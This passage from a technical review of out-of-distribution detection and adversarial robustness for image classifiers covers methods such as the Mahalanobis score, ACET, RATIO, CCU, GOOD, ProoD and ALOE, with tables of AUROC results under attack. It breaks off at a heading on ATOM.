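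Others nevertheless adopted both the method and the way it was tested. Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to a classifier that looks for malaria parasites in microscope images of blood cells. They used the same four attacks. On a ResNet, when the detector accepted 95% of clean images, it caught 98.9% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 73.1% for local intrinsic dimensionality. Their OOD inputs came from a second malaria dataset, so the detector may have responded more to how the images were made than to what they showed.

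### Why the score reacts to both

The assumption of a shared covariance is hard to believe. In a typical softmax classifier, each class spreads outwards from the center of the feature space in its own direction, so one covariance can't describe them all. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) asked why the score does so well anyway.

They took the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and used principal component analysis to rank the directions in which those features vary. If yᵢ is a picture's deviation along direction i and λᵢ the variance of the training data in that direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a simple sum:

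$$\sum_{i=1}^{512} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

They could then split the sum and test its parts. The first nine directions, which hold about 70% of the variance, contain practically everything the classifier needs. A simple classifier that used only those nine reached an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512, while one that used only the other 503 got 20.5%. For detecting house numbers, the roles were reversed:

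| Directions in the Mahalanobis score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% |
| First 9 | 88.1% |
| Remaining 503 | 94.1% |
| All 512, ignoring the classes | 93.9% |

The last row comes from a version with a single mean for the whole training set. With the altered pixels and the extra layers added, this version reached 99.10%, compared with 99.14% for the original, so the method's performance did not depend on the class means that motivated it.

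ID pictures hardly vary in the low-ranked directions, but house numbers and single-step adversarial examples vary more. Dividing by a tiny λᵢ magnifies the difference, as in the example with variances of 4 and 0.01. The method resembles the detector Hendrycks and Gimpel built in 2016 from the lowest-ranked principal components of the pixels, but it uses features instead.

The two kinds of input therefore do resemble each other, at least when attackers ignore the detector. This similarity may also make the score easy to evade. An attacker needs the high-ranked directions to change the label, but the low-ranked ones barely affect it, so nothing obvious stops the attacker from keeping them normal.

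Kamoi and Kobayashi also concluded from the split that ODIN and the Mahalanobis score should complement each other, because ODIN relies on the classifier's confidence and the Mahalanobis score relies mostly on what the classifier ignores. They added ODIN's score to their class-free version of the Mahalanobis score and tested the combination with a DenseNet, another type of network, trained on CIFAR-100. On scenes from LSUN, a dataset not used for tuning, the combination reached an AUROC of 84.5%, compared with 66.3% for ODIN alone and 71.6% for the class-free score alone.

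Adding ODIN made the detector more fragile against adversarial attacks it had not seen. Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute this to attacks manipulating confidence directly. An out-of-distribution image, such as a photo of a house number, isn't designed to do this, so low confidence remains a useful sign that something is wrong. This is a serious problem for unified detection, because a signal that helps detect one kind of input can hurt detection of the other.

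### Training a network for both

A detector added after training can at best reject the perturbed image of a dog. Changing the training might also lead the network to classify the image correctly, and several training methods have been evaluated on both adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection.

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues added a second task to ordinary training, in which the network predicts whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Researchers call this self-supervision because nobody has to label the pictures. Detecting that a dog is upside down requires some information about where its legs and head belong, so the task might correct the reliance on local fragments that Nguyen and colleagues had seen in fooling images. Hendrycks's group reported that the rotation task raised robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training, and that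 it also improved OOD detection. However, they showed the two benefits on separately trained networks, so the results are stronger evidence that the same technique helps with both problems than that a single network can handle both.

Will Grathwohl and colleagues, also in 2019, went back to the idea that a classifier should learn p(x), the probability of the picture itself. Their joint energy-based model gets it from the class scores that an ordinary classifier already computes. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between those scores. If a picture scores 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, subtracting 4 from every score leaves the confidence in "dog" at 84%. The overall level of the scores is therefore free to carry other information, and the model uses it to define

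$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}.$$

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, but it is the same for every picture, so it doesn't affect which pictures rank as more probable. In the example, the logarithm of the sum is about 5.2 before the subtraction and 1.2 after it. The model would therefore rate the second picture about 55 (e⁴) times less probable than the first, while a softmax detector would give both the same score.

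Training has to raise p(x) for real pictures and lower it elsewhere. To find pictures whose probability is too high, the method starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases p(x), with a little randomness at each step. Training then lowers p(x) for the pictures this search produces. The network is thus repeatedly trained on fooling images generated from itself, which is close to what Nguyen and colleagues had tried by hand with their extra class. Grathwohl's group reported that the same model was both better at OOD detection and more robust to attacks, but training was slow and sometimes broke down.

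PixMix, which Hendrycks and another group of colleagues published in 2022, is much simpler. It repeatedly blends training pictures with fractals and other intricate patterns but keeps their labels unchanged. The group tested it on adversarial attacks and anomaly detection, as well as on corrupted pictures and the reliability of confidence estimates. RegMixup, which Karunanayake and colleagues count as a key unified method, instead blends pairs of training pictures. A blend of 60% dog and 40% cat gets a label in the same proportions, and the network trains on these blends along with the original pictures.

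Methods of this kind do not improve OOD detection in general. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in how they were trained. Each was tested with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets. Averaged over all detectors and datasets, a network with ordinary training had an AUROC of 88.9%. RegMixup reached 88.1%, and PixMix reached 88.1% after 90 epochs and 87.3% after 180. Six self-supervised networks scored between 84.1% and 88.0%, though they were trained on tasks other than rotation.

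These averages are consistent with the original papers, which used particular detectors and datasets. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the match between training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the training method (10%) and the detector (7%) combined. A training method can therefore appear to solve both problems when paired with one detector but not improve OOD detection when paired with another.

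### Adversarial training and ordinary OOD inputs

Adversarial training is the most successful defense against adversarial examples, and there is some reason to hope that it also helps with ordinary OOD inputs. A network that small perturbations can't fool might rely on more meaningful features, which might make it less likely to mistake a house number for a truck.

Krumpl and colleagues tested a series of networks suited to this question, adversarially trained at increasing budgets with everything else held constant. The table gives averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. The study did not perturb the OOD images.

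| Training budget per pixel value | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 87.3% | 48.4% |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 85.9% | 53.0% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 80.3% | 65.5% |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |

OOD detection got worse with every increase in the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, the detectors accepted almost three quarters of the OOD images as in-distribution. Detection also got worse for networks trained against Euclidean perturbations. Very small budgets made little difference, but large ones lowered the AUROC to as little as 74.5%.

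Lower accuracy explains part of the damage. Detectors based on confidence tend to flag misclassified ID pictures as OOD, and an adversarially trained network misclassifies more pictures. Across all 56 networks, softmax confidence separated OOD pictures from correctly classified ID pictures with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. If those two figures stayed fixed, a fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 54.6% would lower the overall AUROC by about 5 points. The average detector lost 18 points, so there must be another cause. Krumpl and colleagues point out that adversarial training compresses the margins between class scores, which leaves confidence-based detectors with less information to use. Detectors that measure distances between features declined less.

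The study covers only one network design in detail, but the TRADES network that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. It did worse than their outlier-trained detector on unperturbed house numbers and much better on perturbed ones. Adversarial training on ID pictures can therefore give some protection against attacks on the detector while causing more mistakes when nobody is attacking.

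A detector designed for adversarially trained networks may avoid some of this drawback. Wenxi Chen's group reported that PRO worked well on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, even for OOD images that closely resemble the training classes. Adversarial training keeps a network's confidence steady under small changes to images like those it was trained on, and PRO looks for images where such changes make the confidence drop.

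## High confidence far from the training data

After making their fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a classifier can be confident in regions where it had no training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that nearly every standard network behaves this way if the input is far enough from the training data. Matthias Hein's group in Tübingen then spent several years studying OOD inputs perturbed by an attacker. Their main tools, adversarial training and mathematical guarantees, came from research on adversarial examples.

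### Why confidence grows with distance

The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a number α. For almost every x, the network's confidence approaches 100% as α grows:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \, p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

The proof goes as follows:

1. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. As long as no ReLU in the network switches between the two, each class score is a linear function of the input, v_k · x + a_k. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides and is linear within each.
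2. There are finitely many regions, and all of them are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line. It must eventually enter a region that extends to infinity and stay there.
3. In that region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others, and its lead keeps growing with α.
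4. The softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

The argument fails if two classes have identical v_k in the outermost region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network.

Consider a network with a single input x and two classes, whose scores are 2x and x. For positive x, its confidence is

$$\frac{e^{2x}}{e^{2x} + e^{x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

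which is 73% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 10. If all the training examples lay between 0 and 1, the network would be most confident where it had no data at all. Dividing the scores by a temperature, as ODIN does, only moves the problem further out. With a temperature of 1,000, the confidence reaches 99.995% at x = 10,000.

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed overconfidence on networks being roughly linear, and far from the data a ReLU network is exactly linear along a straight line leading away from it. They had also found that RBF networks stay unconfident on noise. Hein and colleagues proved more generally that an RBF network's predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from the training data.

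Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To see whether it matters in practice, they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1, which pushes many pixels beyond the valid range. But when they moved the pixels back into that range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

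### Outlier exposure and adversarial noise

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem completely. Training can still reduce it for images, and two groups proposed similar training methods at about the same time.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be undecided about pictures that belong to none of their classes. With K classes, outlier exposure minimizes

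$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on ID pictures. The second is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier x′ the same probability for every class. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 91% for "dog" and 1% for each other class has a loss of 4.15, while an even split gives the minimum, 2.30. Goodfellow and colleagues thought an ideal classifier would give rubbish inputs this even split, which requires no extra class.

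For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from it and tested the classifiers on other OOD datasets. The average AUROC of softmax confidence across these datasets rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. A classifier of house numbers trained with the same web pictures also learned to detect emojis and photographed letters. The variety of the outliers seems to matter, since when Hendrycks and colleagues used pictures distorted with noise instead, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before.

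Hein and colleagues used noise so that their method would not depend on a particular collection of OOD pictures. They shuffled the pixels of training pictures or drew pixel values at random, then blurred the results and stretched the contrast. Training for low confidence on this noise worked for the noise itself, but the CIFAR-10 network became confident again when they perturbed the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same weakness in 2014.

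Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore attacks the noise during training. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u - z\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_k \, \log p_k(u)\Big].$$

For each noise image z, PGD searches for 40 steps to find the nearby image u on which the network is most confident, and the training step then lowers the confidence on u. Each pixel value can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. This large limit does little harm here because the perturbed noise still shows nothing recognizable. ACET thus applies the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to inputs that have no correct class. Outlier exposure uses real pictures instead of noise and does not perturb them.

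The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks:

| Inputs to detect | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise perturbed by up to 0.3 | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial examples, budget 0.1 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

ACET almost completely solved the problem of perturbed noise without lowering accuracy, even though the test used 200 PGD steps instead of 40. It also made house numbers easier to detect, but not CIFAR-100 pictures, which look much more like the training data.

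The last row surprised Hein and colleagues, because ACET's training did not include any adversarial examples. The network's average confidence on these examples fell from 100% to 63%. Its AUROC of 51.2% was still no better than chance, but a network trained on SVHN reached 77.8%.

Hein and colleagues borrowed their method from adversarial robustness, but in their introduction they call adversarial examples "a related but different problem." They still test ACET on adversarial examples, reasoning that these typically lie off the data manifold and so are OOD too. Carlini and Wagner had already cast doubt on detectors based on that idea. ACET's mixed results suggest that training against one problem can help with the other, though they do not show that the two are the same.

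### Attacking both kinds of input during training

The obvious next step was to perturb the dogs as well as the inputs without a class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, did this with a method called RATIO. Its loss has one maximization for each kind of input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{i}} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{o}} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big].$$

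The network should keep calling a perturbed dog a dog and remain undecided about a perturbed outlier. For CIFAR-10, the outliers again came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Augustin and colleagues measured perturbations by Euclidean distance and recommended training budgets of 0.25 for ID pictures and 1 for outliers. They tested robust accuracy at 0.5 and attacked OOD pictures at 1. The AUROCs are averages over several OOD datasets:

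| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, unperturbed OOD | AUROC, attacked OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial training on ID pictures | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| ACET, with web pictures instead of noise | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

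RATIO trains a single network to handle the perturbed dog, the plain house number and the perturbed house number. Adding attacked OOD pictures to adversarial training raised robust accuracy, the standard measure of adversarial robustness, from 65.0% to 70.5%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that these pictures teach the network to ignore spurious features, and that the additional data reduces overfitting. ACET alone, with no perturbed ID pictures in training, reached 52.3%.

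Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.1 points on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC under attack was only 54.5%. The tests did not include attacks that make the detector reject a perturbed image of a dog.

Augustin and colleagues also tested a published version of the joint energy-based model from Grathwohl's group, which was supposed to be robust and good at OOD detection. Its AUROC on unperturbed OOD pictures was 75.0%, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary network. Under attack, its AUROC fell to 14.6%.

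### Guarantees around noise

All of these figures under attack depend on how good the attack is. In 2019, the Tübingen group had already begun looking for guarantees that no attack could break. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed how the classifier computes its probabilities, so that confidence has to fall far from the data. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), estimates how common an input is among ID pictures, p(x | ID), and among outliers, p(x | OOD). It then mixes the classifier's answer with an even split over the K classes:

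$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{ID})\, p(x \mid \text{ID}) + \frac{1}{K}\, p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID}) + p(x \mid \text{OOD})}.$$

Bishop had proposed checking the density of the training data separately from the network's output. CCU builds that check into the output, using one density for ID inputs and another for OOD inputs, each a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein require the OOD Gaussians to be at least twice as wide as the ID ones, so the OOD density dominates far from the training data.

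Suppose the ID and OOD densities are both Gaussians centered at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. For the two-class network with scores 2x and x, CCU lowers the confidence at x = 1 from 73% to 63%. At x = 10, the confidence drops from 99.995% to 50%, the lowest possible with two classes.

CCU can also limit the confidence throughout a neighborhood. If R is an upper bound on the ratio p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD) anywhere in the neighborhood, the confidence there cannot exceed

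$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K R}{1 + R}.$$

For each of 200 images of random noise, Meinke and Hein found the largest neighborhood in which CCU's confidence on CIFAR-10 was guaranteed not to exceed 11%. They then attacked other detectors within the same neighborhoods. Softmax confidence, ODIN, outlier exposure and a single-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector all fell to an AUROC of 0.0%, although each had scored at least 96.8% on unperturbed noise. ACET, trained here with web pictures, scored 99.9%, and CCU scored 100%, as its guarantee required. This choice of neighborhoods favored CCU, but the other detectors' failures are still striking because the inputs were obviously meaningless.

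CCU's protection only slightly reduced its performance on standard tests. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network, and its AUROC on unperturbed house numbers was 98.2%, compared with 98.8% for outlier exposure. Meinke and Hein argued that worst-case tests "should become standard in OOD evaluation".

The guarantee is much less useful near real photographs, because a mixture of Gaussians over pixels is too crude to tell a dog from a chimpanzee. It also uses a distance adapted to the training data, and it becomes far weaker when converted into a limit on how much each pixel can change. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the converted guarantee covered nothing on CIFAR-10, even for noise.

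### Interval bounds

To get guarantees around real photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues adapted interval bound propagation, which researchers had developed to certify classifiers against adversarial examples. It follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once:

1. For each pixel value, write down the lowest and highest value the attacker can give it.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, work out the highest possible output by combining positive weights with the highest inputs and negative weights with the lowest. Do the opposite for the lowest possible output.
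3. Repeat this for every layer, up to the class scores.

If $\overline{z}$ and $\underline{z}$ are the upper and lower bounds, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights, step 2 is

$$\overline{z}_{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\,\overline{z}_{l-1} + W^{-}\,\underline{z}_{l-1} + b\big), \qquad \underline{z}_{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\,\underline{z}_{l-1} + W^{-}\,\overline{z}_{l-1} + b\big).$$

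Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. A neuron that computes twice the first minus the second then outputs a value between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

The bounds always hold, but they can be loose. If two neurons both copy the first pixel, the difference between them is always 0, but the intervals only bound it between −0.2 and 0.2. This looseness grows with each layer, so the method works best with shallow networks trained to keep the bounds tight.

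The last step converts bounds on the scores into a bound on confidence. If no class score exceeds any other by more than 1, a ten-class network's confidence cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. Bitterwolf and colleagues developed a method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), that trains the network to make such bounds small for outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, they guaranteed that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value would raise a CIFAR-10 network's confidence above 22.7%.

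This gives two AUROCs for the worst case. The attacked AUROC uses the highest confidence that an attack found for each OOD picture. The guaranteed AUROC uses the highest confidence that the bounds allow. The true worst case lies between them. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.01 (about a third of the usual 8/255), the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unperturbed | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
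|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CCU | 91.6% | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| ACET, with web pictures | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, bounds on 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, bounds on all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

When the bounds applied to every outlier, the guarantee was almost as high as the attacked AUROC, but the model detected unperturbed pictures less well than with ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues blame the web pictures used for training, which still included some objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. Training for low confidence around a web picture of a dog also lowers confidence on CIFAR-10 dogs. They therefore made a version that applies the bounds only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to certify. It detected unperturbed pictures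 much better but had a weaker guarantee.

How much GOOD can guarantee depends heavily on the task. For a house-number classifier with 96.3% accuracy, it guaranteed an AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed by up to 0.03. For MNIST digits against handwritten letters, the AUROC was 99.0% on unperturbed letters, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% for letters perturbed by up to 0.3.

GOOD did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training of the same network, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with interval bounds to resist adversarial examples at 2/255. The difference probably arises because a network only has to be equally unsure about all images close to one of a chimpanzee, but for images close to one of a dog it has to ignore the perturbation and still tell dogs from cats. However, the network's 90%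 accuracy was low for CIFAR-10. Deeper networks reached 95%, but GOOD's bounds were too loose to train them.

### A separate network for rejection

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this limit by using two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small network trained with interval bounds estimates p(ID | x), the probability that the input is in-distribution. An ordinary deep classifier, trained with outlier exposure, chooses between the classes. ProoD combines them as

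$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{ID})\, p(\text{ID} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{ID} \mid x)\big).$$

The small network changes the confidence but never the order of the classes, so it cannot reduce accuracy. It also limits how much confidence an attacker can produce. If p(ID | x) is provably at most 0.3 near a house number, the confidence there is at most 0.3 + 0.7/10, or 37%, even if the attacker completely fools the deep classifier.

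ProoD also addresses the problem described by the ReLU theorem. Meinke and colleagues require all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. Far from the data, the outputs of the ReLUs feeding that layer can only stay constant or grow. If at least one keeps growing, the negative weights push p(ID | x) towards 0, and the predicted class probabilities approach an even split. The proof assumes that at least one does keep growing, which was true in every case they checked.

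The next table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers, again with a budget of 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained the older methods with outliers from OpenImages, because the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset had been withdrawn by its creators over offensive labels. Each range runs from the guaranteed AUROC to the AUROC under attack.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, unperturbed | CIFAR-100, worst case | SVHN, unperturbed | SVHN, worst case |
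|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0–0.9% | 97.3% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 86.0% | 0–4.0% | 99.3% | 0–4.6% |
| GOOD, bounds on 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 76.7% | 47.1–57.1% | 90.8% | 43.4–76.8% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1–46.8% | 98.3% | 53.3–54.1% |

Unlike GOOD, ProoD kept the accuracy of outlier exposure and nearly all of its ability to detect unperturbed out-of-distribution pictures. It also provably limits the damage an attacker can do, though the guarantees are modest, and the one against CIFAR-100 is worse than chance.

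With a fixed threshold, the guarantee was almost worthless, as ProoD's FPR95 on attacked house numbers was 100%. Meinke and colleagues wrote that no method at the time could give a useful guarantee on this measure. ProoD did better on larger images. For a classifier of nine kinds of animals from ImageNet, it guaranteed AUROCs of 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft.

ACET scored low under attack, although it had reached 74.5% against CIFAR-100 a year earlier. The two evaluations used different networks and outliers, and Meinke and colleagues found that ACET's training was unreliable and sometimes produced almost no robustness. A published ACET model for CIFAR-10 kept an AUROC of 87.6% on attacked images of house numbers, while the one for CIFAR-100 fell to 0.0%. Published models of ATOM, another adversarially trained detector, failed the same tests.

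Weak attacks can easily miss such failures. Training against perturbed outliers makes the confidence nearly flat around them. Where it is completely flat, the gradient is zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several different points and added one that does not use gradients.

They did not try to protect perturbed ID pictures, because doing so usually lowers accuracy. They also questioned whether every slightly perturbed picture of a dog is still in-distribution, as Chen and colleagues' definition requires. They wrote that a picture with camera noise is still in-distribution, but that a highly atypical perturbation should arguably make it OOD. ProoD can still be added to a classifier that is already robust. When they added it to a CIFAR-10 classifier from RobustBench with a robust accuracy of 58.5% at 8/255, the robust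 accuracy stayed the same, and detection of both unperturbed and attacked OOD pictures improved in all but one comparison.

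## Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors and the defences against them

The Tübingen group's work on overconfidence led it to study perturbed OOD inputs. Other researchers started with attacks and studied how hard it was to fool existing detectors. Most of the defences they then built have no mathematical guarantee, so their reported robustness depends on how strong the attack was and whether it targeted the detector.

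### Attacks from two sides

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019), by Vikash Sehwag and colleagues, points out that research on OOD detection had not considered adversaries, while research on adversarial examples had always started from ID inputs. Sehwag's group perturbed OOD inputs so that a classifier would assign them to a class the attacker chose. These inputs evaded both the OOD detectors of the time and defenses against adversarial examples. Wagner and Soto had disguised abnormal activity in a similar way in 2002 to evade an intrusion detector.

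An attacker can also make a detector reject an ID input. Chen and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study this attack on OOD detectors. The earlier work they list, including ACET and the certified detectors, dealt mainly with perturbed OOD inputs. Chen and colleagues perturbed ID and OOD inputs at once.

Later papers differ in which pictures they attack. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) shows individual pictures moved from ID to OOD and from OOD to ID, but measures AUROC only with perturbed OOD pictures. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Mohammad Azizmalayeri and colleagues attack the ID pictures alone, the OOD pictures alone, and both together. They point out that attacking both in effect doubles the perturbation budget.

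### Existing detectors under very small perturbations

Chen and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget, and ran PGD for 10 steps. The table gives averages over six OOD datasets for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both kinds of picture perturbed:

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
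| Softmax confidence | 91.6% | 10.3% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| ODIN | 93.9% | 28.5% | 25.8% | 93.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.5% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 89.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 100.0% |

The AUROC of softmax confidence held up better for a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, falling from 98.5% to 73.3%, which is still well above chance. But the FPR95 rose from 1.1% to 97.6%, so a detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures would also have accepted almost every perturbed OOD picture.

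Chen and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier, again at 1/255, and tested nine detectors on the adversarial examples. With thresholds set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the adversarial examples. The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues had tuned separately for adversarial examples, rejected 7% when tuned for OOD inputs. Chen and colleagues took these results as support for their definition, under which a slightly perturbed dog is still in-distribution.

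By 2022 detectors had become much better on unperturbed pictures, mostly because of large networks pretrained on large datasets. Fort attacked some of the best on a hard task, telling CIFAR-100 pictures from CIFAR-10 pictures, which look alike and differ only in what they show. People reach an AUROC of about 96% on this task. Three of the four detectors used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The fourth used CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. This detector scores a picture by its best match among the ID class names minus its best match among the OOD class names, so it needs the OOD class names in advance.

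The attack took up to 30 small gradient steps on each of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures. These are the results when no pixel value had changed by more than 1/255:

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, OOD pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | Below 10% |

In one example, a picture of an airplane had a Mahalanobis distance of about 2,800, typical of the OOD pictures. The attack reduced it to about 600, well inside the range of the CIFAR-100 pictures, without visibly changing the airplane.

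The transformer enlarges each CIFAR picture to 384 by 384 pixels, which gives the attacker 144 times as many values to change. Fort found that detectors working at lower resolution were more robust. This fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that a perturbation's effect grows with the number of pixel values.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set. Fort found it the most robust of the four scores, and averaging the scores of several detectors also helped. Neither is a defense at the usual budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the relative Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its AUROC was 44.6% when the OOD images were attacked and 2.5% when both the in-distribution and OOD images were attacked.

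### ALOE

Chen and colleagues proposed adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure (ALOE), which trains a classifier against both attacks at once. ALOE uses the same loss as RATIO but limits the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean distance. Before each training step, PGD perturbs both the ID pictures and the outliers, which again come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Any detector based on confidence can then use the trained classifier.

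On CIFAR-10, with both ID and OOD images attacked at 1/255, ordinary adversarial training on ID images gave an AUROC of 66.7%. Adding unperturbed outliers to the training data raised it to 78.4%, and ALOE, which perturbs the outliers too, raised it to 91.3%. Replacing softmax confidence with ODIN's score brought it to 92.7%. This last gain is less certain than the others because the attack was based on the network's softmax output and left out the change ODIN makes to the pixels.

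Without an attack, ALOE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 94.1% to 93.9%, and its AUROC of 98.3% was close to that of outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%, and the AUROC was 83.7%, compared with 87.7% for outlier exposure. ALOE also raised the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at 1/255 from 25.4% to 84.0%.

The main weakness of these results is the perturbation budget. Even at 1/255, ALOE with ODIN accepted 41.6% of attacked OOD images at the 95% threshold, compared with 4.5% without an attack. At 4/255 it accepted 78.5%, and its AUROC was 78.8%.

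### ATOM

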